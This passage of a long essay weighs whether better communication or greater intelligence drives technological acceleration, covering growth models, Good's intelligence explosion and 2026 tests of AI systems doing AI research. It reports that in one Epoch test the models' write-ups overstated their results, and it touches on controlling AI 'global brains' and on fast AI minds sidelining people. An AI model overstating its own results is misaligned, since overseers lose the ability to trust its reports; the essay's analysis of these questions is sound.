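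Kurzweil's three doubling times are too few to show which curve is right. On a hyperbola, the doubling time falls at a constant rate. If each of his figures stands for the middle of its period, the doubling time fell by a year roughly every 27 years, and a hyperbola through those points reaches infinity in about 2010. Computing power did not become infinite then, so his choice of a curve without a fixed end date was safer.

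Kurzweil's best-known estimate is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He assumes that the rate doubles every decade. If every year in a decade counts at the rate reached by the decade's end, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 15,000. The bigger uncertainty is what a "year of progress" measures, since that depends on which inventions count as major shifts.

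Kurzweil agrees that people as they are now could not keep up, so in his view better communication would not be enough without better minds. He expects the acceleration to continue because scientists will merge with their technology, and he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's.

### Bits sent and ideas understood

One objection to Heylighen's figures is that they count the bits that arrive without measuring whether anyone understands them. A forwarded email keeps its wording, but each reader may still misread or ignore it, in which case the information is lost after transmission rather than during it.

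Turchin wrote that by the 1960s scientists had to choose between reading articles and working. American estimates suggested that 10 to 20% of research and experimental design work would have been unnecessary if people had known about similar work. For one type of Soviet coal-mining machine, examiners rejected 40% of applications for invention certificates as repetitions in 1946, and 85% in 1961. Scientific publishing grew rapidly in those years, yet finding out what others had done apparently became harder. Heylighen conceded that the internet has the same problem. He thought a discovery posted online could change the world's outlook within days, but was more likely to disappear under less relevant material.

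The philosopher Alfred Nordmann attacked a more ambitious forecast in *Singular Simplicity* (2008). He reports that people could send 2 bits a minute from the brain to a computer in 2002, and 40 bits, or five letters, in 2006. Believers in the Singularity extrapolated from these two figures to the speed of speech by 2020. But any number of curves fit two points. An exponential gives 1.4 million bits a minute in 2020, or about 180,000 letters, while a straight line gives 173 bits, or about 22 letters. Ordinary speech is in between, at very roughly 800 letters a minute.

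Nordmann's deeper objection is that the effort of sending the bits was a greater limit than the transmission rate. It took great concentration and was far more tedious than speaking. To remove that burden, researchers would have to know much more about how particular thoughts correspond to processes in the brain. He makes a similar point about medical tests that extract more and more measurements from a drop of blood, when doctors already have more data than they can use. These are strong arguments against a merger of nervous systems any time soon, but they are weaker against Heylighen's version, in which people can contribute with a keyboard.

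Heylighen's best reply would be that the medium does part of the thinking. The 2026 essay describes a shared environment that stores information, highlights what is relevant and guides the next contribution. An editor who corrects a date on Wikipedia doesn't need to understand the whole article, let alone the encyclopedia. The relevant measure is then how much the shared work improves, and it can improve a lot even if each person takes in very little.

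This is convincing for work that people can divide into small pieces and check separately, but less so for a new theory, whose parts may make sense only to someone who has all of them in mind at once. The reply also depends on contributors wanting much the same thing. One reader of the essay objected that ants cooperate because they share an interest in the colony's reproduction, whereas people's goals often conflict. Wikipedia can settle many disputes over wording, but spammers and propagandists can use a shared medium just as easily.

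### The global brain in 2025 and 2026

A recent objection to the idea of a single mind is also based on conflicting goals. In 2007 Heylighen thought humanity unlikely to split into rival superorganisms, partly because global communication would make people's preferences and standards more alike. Ronfeldt (2025), in *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, replies that communication has done "quite the contrary", and that competing superorganisms now look more likely. This weakens the forecast of one global brain more than it does the claim that communication speeds up invention, since rival powers can still learn from each other's discoveries.

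Recent versions of the idea give machines a larger role. The blogger thesephist (2025) gives a short version of the communication thesis in *Updates on 2025/9/7*, writing that the media of each period guide the design of intelligence. The examples run from speech, writing and the internet to the networks inside supercomputers, which connect chips rather than people. *LLM-Assisted Iterative Evolution with Swarm Intelligence Toward SuperBrain* (2025) proposes that millions of users and the language models they talk to could develop together, as an alternative to AI systems that improve themselves. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2026) argues that increasingly capable AI systems will link their users, cloud platforms and everyday devices into one or more global brains with goals of their own, and asks how anyone could control them.

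Heylighen is less worried. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that living things have goals because they must constantly maintain themselves to survive, whereas language models produce text for others and take their goals from users' prompts. He concludes that the models have no drive to dominate people. But they have learned knowledge and values from human writing, which helps them pick out what is relevant. This strengthens his reply about bits and ideas. In 2007 the medium could only rank documents, and people still had to read them. A language model can answer a particular question by drawing on far more text than any person could read.

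On this view, AI is a better medium for human thought, not a rival to it. But even if a model has no goals of its own, people may not set the pace of the work, and they did not in the case of OpenAI's mathematics papers.

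## The view that intelligence, not communication, is the driver

Communication can only spread what some mind has already produced. If people can't follow a proof, sending it to one another won't help them understand it. Human brains have changed very little since before the first farms, so the same kind of mind produced every acceleration up to now, from agriculture to the computer. If minds could improve, and could use each improvement to make the next, past growth might be a poor guide to what followed.

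### Good's argument

I. J. Good had been working on this idea for years before his 1965 paper. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he explained why he thought such a machine was within reach. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years went into the human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine baby would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than an ordinary machine baby. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

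The 1965 version, which Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, is shorter:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

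In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good expected people to design only the first of these machines, and the machines themselves to design all later ones. He called the first one the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky's quotation leaves out this condition, though Vinge includes it.

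The definition guarantees a machine that is better at design than any person, but not that the improvement continues. Suppose the first machine scores 100 for design ability, its successor 110, the next 115 and the one after that 117.5. If the gains keep halving, each machine is better than the last but none reaches 120. Good's argument therefore needs a further premise, which the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Whether this holds is the subject of the formal models of the AI research feedback.

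The definition also compares the machine with one person at a time, but thousands of engineers design a modern computer together, using the published work of thousands more. A machine could be better than any one of them and still be worse than the whole industry. Its owners could run many copies, but then the outcome would depend on how well the copies worked together.

Good's predicted dates for an ultraintelligent machine were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that one would be built within the twentieth century. These errors do little to weaken his argument, which is about what happens after such a machine exists.

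### Dividing the credit

Yudkowsky asks how much of humans' advantage over chimpanzees, such as being able to land on the Moon, comes from cleverer individuals and how much from there being many more humans, who can pass on what they know. If numbers and language explain most of it, a machine cleverer than a human might have a much smaller advantage over humans than humans have over chimpanzees. He compares the problem to an investor who knows only a portfolio's total return, so that attributing more of it to shares leaves less to attribute to bonds.

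He then considers arguments on both sides. Chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly between brains would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years, so communication isn't enough. But no single brain could have discovered electricity and put it to use, because that took thinking that accumulated across populations and centuries. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that humans have already crossed, nobody can gain by crossing it again. But humans may have only just crossed it. They can't copy a complete skill from one head to another or make a thousand Einsteins, and AI systems might do both. The first 1% of this ability may also have brought most of the benefit, although printing seems to have brought greater returns than speech or writing did, which would count against that.

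Yudkowsky concludes that humans have probably crossed some large thresholds but are very unlikely to have crossed them all. He admits that growth records alone can hardly settle the matter.

His replies support the communication account more than he acknowledges. Printing did not improve people's brains, so if it brought large benefits, better communication was still bringing them long after people had language. A thousand Einsteins who could share thoughts would be a gain in communication as well as in the number of clever people.

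The contributions of intelligence and communication may multiply, whereas the comparison with a portfolio assumes that they add. Suppose that a species' achievements equal its members' intelligence times how well they share knowledge, and that chimpanzees score 1 on both and humans 10 on both. Humans then achieve 100 times as much as chimpanzees. If humans lost only one of these advantages, they would achieve 10, so each seems to account for 90 of the 100, and there is no correct way to divide the credit. It is more useful to ask which of the two is easier to improve now, and the answer may differ from the one for prehistory.

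Yudkowsky finds some independent evidence in brain size. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. As brains evolved to be more efficient, they could have shrunk and done the same work with less energy. They grew instead, to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so additional thinking must have been worth the energy it used. He also points out that John von Neumann was far more productive than an average scientist, though his brain wasn't even twice the average size, which suggests that better thinking doesn't require a much larger brain. But a large brain is also worth the energy if there is a great deal worth learning from other people.

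### The collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna think this is the main reason humans succeeded. In *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016), they argue that inventions come less from rare geniuses than from large groups whose members learn from one another. Much invention comes from luck, small improvements and new combinations of old ideas. It should then speed up when more people are in contact, when they copy more accurately and when they try more varied things. Communication also makes individuals cleverer, because each person inherits tools for thinking, such as a system of numbers.

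Henrich's best-known illustration, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in 1861 in a part of Australia where the Yandruwandha people lived without trouble. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha also ate, but didn't prepare it in the way that makes it safe. Their intelligence was no substitute for knowledge that the Yandruwandha had built up over generations. However, the case shows only what intelligence can't do in a few months without equipment. A chemist with a laboratory might have found out what was wrong with the fern.

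A 2007 experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues gives more systematic support. Children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but far better on tests of learning from others. Adults would have beaten the chimpanzees on everything, but that would not have separated the two explanations, because adults have both mature brains and decades of learning from other people.

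Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a shared blog in 2008 about what this history implies for AI. According to Yudkowsky, who notes that Hanson has not confirmed the description, Hanson thinks no single AI would matter much beside an economy of more than seven billion people. In this view, progress in AI would come mostly from everybody's innovations, and growth would rise gradually as machines took over more of the work, until the world economy doubled every month to a year. When someone expects AIs to have an ability that humans lack, Hanson asks why humans lack it. He also asks why AIs would escape the obstacles that humans face.

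Yudkowsky answers that humans are bad at combining their minds. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best individual members, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Its members had only speech and argument, and could not copy an analysis directly into each other's minds. Yudkowsky notes, however, that Kasparov was reading the team's discussions during the game, which makes his win less impressive. The communication account would also predict the team's improvement over its best individual members.

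His other example is science. He thinks it changed the world no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the number of scientists grew vastly. He mostly blames human institutions, whose faults AIs need not share. But he concedes that if problems are getting harder, or if each discovery has to wait for an earlier one, AIs working in parallel would not do much better than people.

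History can test only one side of this disagreement, because connections among people have changed enormously while their brains have hardly changed. Yudkowsky himself attributes the difference between the eleventh and twenty-first centuries mainly to time, which let discoveries build on one another, and only slightly, if at all, to genetic change. That is good evidence that accumulated knowledge drove past progress, but it cannot show how much progress better minds would add. Finding out would require improving the minds in a group without changing how they communicate, and then doing the reverse. Researchers can do this with AI by putting a better model into the same team, or by running the same model with and without messages.

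### Faster thinking and better thinking

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter distinguished a speed explosion, in which minds do the same thinking in less time, from an intelligence explosion, in which they think better. If a whole society sped up a hundredfold, an outsider would see a century of progress in a year, but the society's members would notice nothing unusual because everything around them would have sped up too.

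An example from Yudkowsky shows why speed can't always replace quality. Given unlimited time and paper, a person incapable of understanding linear algebra could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand. The person still wouldn't understand linear algebra, even though the simulated von Neumann would.

Speed matters most when each step depends on the one before. A neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps, although billions of neurons can work in parallel. An ordinary 2013 processor could carry out about 10¹⁴ sequential steps in a day. Yudkowsky nevertheless expects better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware, and notes that the dominant species on earth isn't the one with the fastest neurons.

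Faster thinking also helps some fields more than others. Particle physicists have to wait for accelerators and astronomers for telescopes, while mathematicians need little except thought. Unsurprisingly, mathematics has produced the most dramatic AI results of 2026. People who generalize from those results may overestimate how much AI can speed up research that depends on slow experiments.

Faster thinking also makes communication delays matter more. For a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, waiting one second for a reply is like a person waiting 17 minutes, and waiting a day for a human colleague is like waiting nearly three years. Faster minds would therefore gain more from better communication with one another and have less reason to keep people in the conversation.

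### AI systems as AI researchers

Good's explosion can start only when machines improve on the work of their human designers. Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) argues that AI systems already do a major part of that work, since they write much of the code and increasingly test it. Clark cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In 2022 GPT-3.5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 30 seconds. By early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 did so on tasks that take about 12 hours, so the length had doubled more than ten times in four years.

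The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handled the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from only a loosely specified prompt. Anthropic says its model Claude can do the incremental research between major shifts in approach, but that no AI can yet design its own successor without human help.

Tests of invention show how much AI models still lack. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports early results from a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, and asked them to invent a training technique. It compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had no internet access, and neither had seen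 the paper that introduced SDPO.

Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but its method slowed training. After correcting for that, Epoch credited it with 15%, and even this seemed to come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by luck more likely, and their write-ups overstated the results. A person would have to check everything, which reduces the time saved.

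SDPO was a demanding comparison because it is an idea that worked. Many human researchers with the same resources would also have failed to match it, so the test doesn't show that the models are worse than a typical researcher. The test also covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that models have improved very quickly over the past year.

The follow-up test bears more directly on the dispute between intelligence and communication. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, and so had already been exposed to the human researchers' idea. Astra based its method on part of SDPO and got the highest score, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Exposure to the idea helped, but the models also needed the skill to make it work, as defenders of the intelligence view would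 expect.

Other tests had similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) worked on the questions behind unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A newer test, FrontierML, gave agents only 12 hours for each of 25 research challenges and left them to design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell below the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026). By late 2026 AI was speeding up AI research considerably, but people still supplied much of the originality and judgement, so the feedback that Good described was only partly in place.

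### Teams of agents

These tests mostly measure what a model can do alone. In 1962, Good had already imagined machines that could communicate well enough "to act as a single machine", unlike human committees, which have to rely on slow speech. If the links were tight enough, whether there was one machine or several would be a matter of definition. In a note he also raised the possibility that a brain with too many neurons would be impossible to organise, just as a company or a country can be too large. On this view, intelligence and communication differ partly in scale, because a mind depends on communication among its own parts.

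The clearest test of such a team so far is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 88 hours, about 10,000 agents found a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided its agents into groups, asking some to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. Agents could message others in their own group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. A group of nearly 100 first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution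 to build on. Later the researchers used Codex, the company's coding system, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to others, including the group that went on to find the proof.

This resembles the process Heylighen described, in which people improve on solutions that others have left in a shared medium. But people organised part of the agents' work, by deciding which problem looked most promising and moving results between groups.

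People had also started the effort because of a partly mistaken rumour. It cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard that two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set that includes Navier–Stokes, had been solved. They later traced the rumour to Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had in fact solved a version of the Euler problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Axios raises the wider question of whether scientists can safely use such tools for unpublished discoveries. Scientists who decide that they can't may share less with the systems that could help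 them most.

OpenAI also published figures that give a rough idea of how much the agents communicated. While solving Navier–Stokes, the 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages over 88 hours, or about one message per agent every 20 minutes. They also produced about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. That is about 48,000 tokens for every message, roughly the length of a short novel. Unless the messages were extremely long, most of this output was the agents' own reasoning, and they only occasionally reported to one another.

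On the other problems OpenAI attempted, agents produced about 77,000 tokens per message. The Navier–Stokes agents therefore sent more messages for the amount of work they did. This might have helped them succeed, or they might have had more to report once they were making progress.

The result can't show whether better minds or better communication mattered more, because during the effort OpenAI both replaced the model with a further-trained version and pooled the groups' insights. A fairer comparison would give two sets of agents the same model and the same number of tokens, but let only one set exchange messages. Repeating the comparison with a weaker model would show whether communication helps able agents more than less able ones, as it should if the effects of intelligence and communication multiply.

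## The view that the acceleration has ended or will level off

On the usual measures, progress stopped speeding up decades ago, though both the communication view and the intelligence view assume that it still is. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to the economist David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) reports that births peaked at 146 million in 2012 and fell to 132 million in 2025, and cites the United Nations' forecast that population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. The world economy is still growing, but more slowly than before. A comment on the post *Hyperbolic growth* puts its growth at around 6% in 1965 and around 3.5% three doublings later, a fall the commenter thinks is unprecedented.

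Growth stopped accelerating much earlier in the richest countries, where it depends mostly on new ideas, than in the world as a whole. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that output per head in these countries has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. World growth kept rising until the 1960s, as population surged and countries such as Japan caught up.

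This is hard to reconcile with the communication account. The telephone, radio, television, the internet and the smartphone all arrived during those 150 years. If they had greatly sped up invention, growth at the frontier should have risen at some point, and it didn't. The internet is the hardest case to explain because it comes closer than anything before it to Heylighen's shared medium. Yet the world economy grew faster in the 1960s, when scientists exchanged results by post, than it has since the internet spread.

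One defence of continued acceleration is that the statistics miss much of what people gain from new technology. The economist Brad DeLong once added an extra quadrupling to world growth between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman, in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), decided against this adjustment because goods had also improved before 1800. The adjustment would add only 0.7 percentage points to annual growth if spread evenly over the two centuries. The statistics could hide an acceleration only if they missed more of the gains with each decade.

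A better defence is that growth would have slowed even more if communication had not improved. Whether this is plausible depends on why the acceleration ended.

### How the loop came apart

The best-known explanation is Scott Alexander's 2019 essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, published on his blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander calls parts of it very speculative and credits most of the good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He starts from Kremer's loop between population and invention, though he attributes it to von Foerster.

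There is a limit to how fast population can grow, however, because a woman can have only so many children. Once technology improved faster than population could grow, people became richer. Alexander dates this to about 1650 in England and Holland. In his reading, total output stayed on its old curve through the Industrial Revolution, but more of it went into higher incomes. Then parents began to have fewer children than they could afford, first in countries such as Britain and by the 1960s worldwide. Extra output now paid for machines such as tractors, which did people's work but, in Alexander's words, "can't invent things".

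The number of researchers went on growing, because a larger share of people went into research. But discoveries also became harder to make. To see how these forces combine, suppose that technology, A, grows at a rate of

cN/√A

where N is the number of researchers and c is how productive each one is at a given level of technology. The square root is only an example of how progress might get harder. If N is constant, the growth rate halves each time technology quadruples. If N grows half as fast as A, the growth rate stays constant. If N grows in proportion to A, the growth rate keeps rising and technology reaches a finite-time singularity. Davidson makes the general point in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. In the most plausible models, steady growth requires a growing population, and growth can run away if extra output creates extra people.

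Better communication would raise c. Doubling c doubles the growth rate at first, but if N is constant, the rate falls back to its original level by the time technology has quadrupled. The internet may therefore have helped research a great deal, while the growing difficulty of research offset the benefit. This is consistent with better communication speeding up technological progress, but the feedback is too weak to produce runaway growth. Growth at the frontier is only steady after 150 years of better media and many more researchers.

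Growth has also been surprisingly steady. Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet output per head has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Americans could use foreign inventions, and more of them became researchers, but Alexander's account doesn't explain why these gains offset the slowdown in population growth so closely.

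### What the long record can show

Alexander takes for granted that growth was hyperbolic before it broke. Roodman's 2020 paper, which Roodman reissued in May 2026 with data still ending in 2019, tests this more rigorously than earlier work had. It covers gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. He puts this at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, when 4 million people lived on the equivalent of $400 a year each, and at $73.6 trillion in 2019. He then fitted an equation of roughly this form:

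growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shocks

Y is gross world product, and s, B and δ are constants to estimate. The exponent r in the general growth equation is B + 1, so growth is super-exponential if B is positive. The shocks have lasting effects, so a plague can delay all later growth. Output explodes by 3000 BC in one simulated history, but in others it still hasn't by AD 5000.

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so doubling the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. In simulations starting from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years.

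Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally, and his own tests count against the date. When he fitted the model only to earlier data and used it to predict the next figure, output was surprisingly high in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and surprisingly low for every figure since 1990. The predicted date also moves back as data is added. The median was 2031 using data up to 2000, and 2047 using data up to 2019, so it was still 28 years ahead. On a smooth curve with these values, the growth rate is 1/(0.55 × years left), which gives 6.5% for 2019 and almost 9% for 2026, more than twice the rate at which the world economy is growing.

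Hanson had earlier fitted a similar record, going back two million years, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He used a sequence of eras, each with its own constant growth rate, in which one era can blend gradually into the next.

| Era | Doubling time of world output | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
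| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

This model's average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. The comparison favours Hanson's model because its formula has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has at most three. Growth in separate eras doesn't rule out a Singularity. If the next era brought a similar speed-up, output would double every one to two weeks, or within days according to a later version of Hanson's paper.

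Growth in recent decades also fits this model poorly. The economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and because the transition to the industrial era was still under way, the doubling time should have been falling towards 6.3 years. Instead, output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

Hanson noticed that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. He thought this hinted, "though only weakly", that industrial growth depends on networks of specialists who share knowledge. A new way of communicating might then set the growth rate for a whole era, and later improvements might not raise it. This idea fits the steady growth at the frontier better than Heylighen's continuous acceleration does, but Hanson has only a few eras to generalise from.

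Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that the early data can support a hyperbola. He traced the figures to their sources and compared them with newer archaeological evidence. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel accepts that growth rose around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this rise continued an older trend, and a single jump fits the data at least as well.

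Even a modest error in one population estimate can change the result. If population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1 and 265 million in AD 1000, it grew by about 0.037% a year in the first period and 0.044% in the second. If the true figure for AD 1 was half as large again, at 255 million, the rates become 0.042% and 0.004%, and a slight acceleration turns into a tenfold slowdown. Roodman tested for errors in the ancient data, and his median date moved only between 2043 and 2050. However, he raised or lowered all the early figures together, which doesn't test for an error at a single date.

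Christiano largely accepted Garfinkel's criticism of the ancient data, but replied that growth since 1500, where the data are better, rose continuously and fits three exponentials badly. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman added that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B is 1, as in Kremer's model, although any B above 0 leads to a singularity. Both replies are fair, but neither accounts for the slowdown since the 1960s. That slowdown falls in the best-measured part of the record, and both Roodman's curve and Hanson's eras fail to capture it.

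### S-curves

Many sceptics think the slowdown was only to be expected. One reader of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* wrote that to fit past data and then stop working is "the natural fate of models of early growth of anything". Growth that starts fast and then runs into a limit typically follows an S-curve, such as

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/L)

where L is the ceiling. While A is far below L, growth is almost exponential at the rate k. When A reaches half of L, the growth rate has halved, and only one more doubling is possible.

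It is hard to tell from the early part of the curve how high the ceiling is, and so whether growth will level off soon or much later. If k is 2% a year and A has reached 10, growth is 1.8% a year under a ceiling of 100 and 2.0% under a ceiling of 10,000.

If the recent slowdown took the world economy's growth from 6% to 3.5% while output rose eightfold, an S-curve fitted to those figures has a ceiling only 2.2 times output at the end of the period. But on that curve, growth would have fallen gradually, to 5.6% after output first doubled and 4.9% after it doubled again. Most of the fall actually came by the early 1980s and growth has been fairly steady since, so the slowdown looks more like a break in the feedback that drove the acceleration than the approach of a ceiling.

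Particular technologies level off. Roodman observes that aircraft changed far more in the half-century before the Moon landing and the Boeing 747 than in the half-century after. Technology as a whole can keep growing if new fields take off while old ones flatten, but it could also follow a single large S-curve made of many small ones. DeLong (2017), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, describes a transformation of work and home life that began in 1750. He expects the world to grow into patterns set in the twentieth century, which would mean that the great break with earlier human life has already happened.

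### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, applies similar doubts to AI. The hypothesis is that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, which he considers unlikely unless its defenders produce stronger evidence. According to a summary by Riley Harris, he gives several reasons to expect slower growth: researchers make the easiest discoveries first, one component that is hard to improve can hold back all the others, progress runs into financial and physical constraints, and better hardware brings much smaller gains in intelligence.

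For the last of these, Thorstad cites the number of transistors on the best chips, which rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. This is his weakest argument, since intelligence has no agreed unit. One of his examples is chess, where exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in rating. Ord pointed out that these gains are exponential on another scale.

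The argument that the easy discoveries have already been made is stronger, but it can't by itself explain why growth stopped accelerating. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, argues that research has always been getting harder, even when the economy was growing fastest. Something else must have changed, and a good candidate is that higher output no longer leads to faster population growth.

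Bottlenecks limit the gains from better communication just as much as the gains from AI. If AI did nine-tenths of the work in a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would take a tenth of the original time, and faster AI couldn't shorten it further. If inventors spend a tenth of their time waiting for information, perfect communication makes them only 11% faster. This may be the simplest explanation of how transmission could improve a billionfold without visibly affecting growth. But people can often work around a bottleneck. One critic of Thorstad's argument points out that AI developers who run short of data can create more, or look for methods that need less.

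If world energy use grew at 2.3% a year, it would rise tenfold each century. In about 400 years it would match all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and in about 2,500 the output of every star in the Milky Way. Magnus Vinding calculates in *The future of growth* that turning the galaxy's remaining ordinary matter into stars would then allow only about 50 more years of such growth. Physical limits must therefore end exponential growth within a few thousand years, which is soon by the standards of human history but too far off to determine whether a Singularity will come this century.

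Hyperbolic growth would reach the same limits much sooner. Suppose an economy is on Roodman's curve, 21 years before the curve goes to infinity, and its energy use rises in step with output. About seven weeks before that date, it would use as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight. It would then have to level off, but at thousands of times its present size.

The acceleration could also end in collapse. Roodman also ran a simulation with a slowly renewing stock of natural resources that production uses up. Output exploded, exhausted the resources and fell to zero. This isn't a realistic forecast, because the simulated people don't change their behaviour as resources run out, but it shows that a feedback strong enough to produce an explosion can also lead to a collapse.

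### Restarting the loop

If growth stopped accelerating because extra output no longer produced extra inventors, AI could restart the acceleration. Alexander argues that the machines wouldn't need to be much cleverer than people. A richer economy could build more AI researchers, whose discoveries would make it richer still. Unlike parents, the owners of these AIs would have a direct financial reason to keep adding more, and could do so far faster than people can raise children.

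Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, shows how such a restart could follow a long period of steady growth. While people of fixed intelligence I design the machines, AI of level A grows exponentially:

dA/dt = kIA

Once A reaches I, AI takes over the design work, and growth becomes hyperbolic:

dA/dt = kA²

In Kendiukhov's example, computing speed doubles every 18 months and people start with a hundredfold advantage. AI catches up after ten years and becomes infinite about two years later. Growth during the first ten years shows no sign of this. The timetable is only illustrative, because Kendiukhov treats processor speed as if it were design ability and has the machines take over all at once. He also shows that no finite-time singularity occurs if AI's growth rate depends only on the logarithm of its intelligence.

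The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that forecasts of this kind depend on "knife-edge" assumptions. Growth eventually slows if each addition to machines and other capital brings slightly less than a proportional increase in output, but keeps accelerating if it brings slightly more. This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any exact date, but it doesn't support a forecast of steady growth, which requires exactly proportional returns. As Roodman points out, standard models produce steady growth only because economists assume that technology or population grows steadily for reasons outside the model.

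It also matters whether AI replaces researchers or only helps them. When a reader suggested that AI would help researchers long before it did research itself, Alexander answered that this help might not be enough. If one AI system doubles a scientist's progress, a second won't triple it, whereas the old loop could keep adding people. Similarly, a scientist gains a great deal from a first internet connection and almost nothing from a second, so a richer world can't speed up research indefinitely by buying more of them. It would have to keep inventing better ways to communicate, or find another source of researchers.

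## Whether better communication speeds up invention

Communication has improved over the centuries along with population, wealth and education, so researchers can't isolate its effect on invention from that long record. Economists have instead looked for times when communication became much cheaper for some people than for others, or suddenly broke down. Anthropologists have studied societies cut off by the sea, and psychologists have run experiments on groups whose members can or can't see one another's work.

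Better communication could have a level effect, which raises technology once by some proportion and leaves its growth rate unchanged, or a growth effect, which raises the growth rate permanently. Suppose technology is growing by 2% a year. If a new medium adds 20% to its level, technology reaches 3.2 times its starting level after 50 years. If the medium instead raises growth to 2.4% a year, it reaches 3.3 times. No historical data could distinguish those two results, but after 200 years technology would reach 63 times its starting level with the level effect and 115 times with the growth effect. The distinction matters for the communication feedback because a level effect produces no further acceleration until there is another improvement.

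### Cheaper communication

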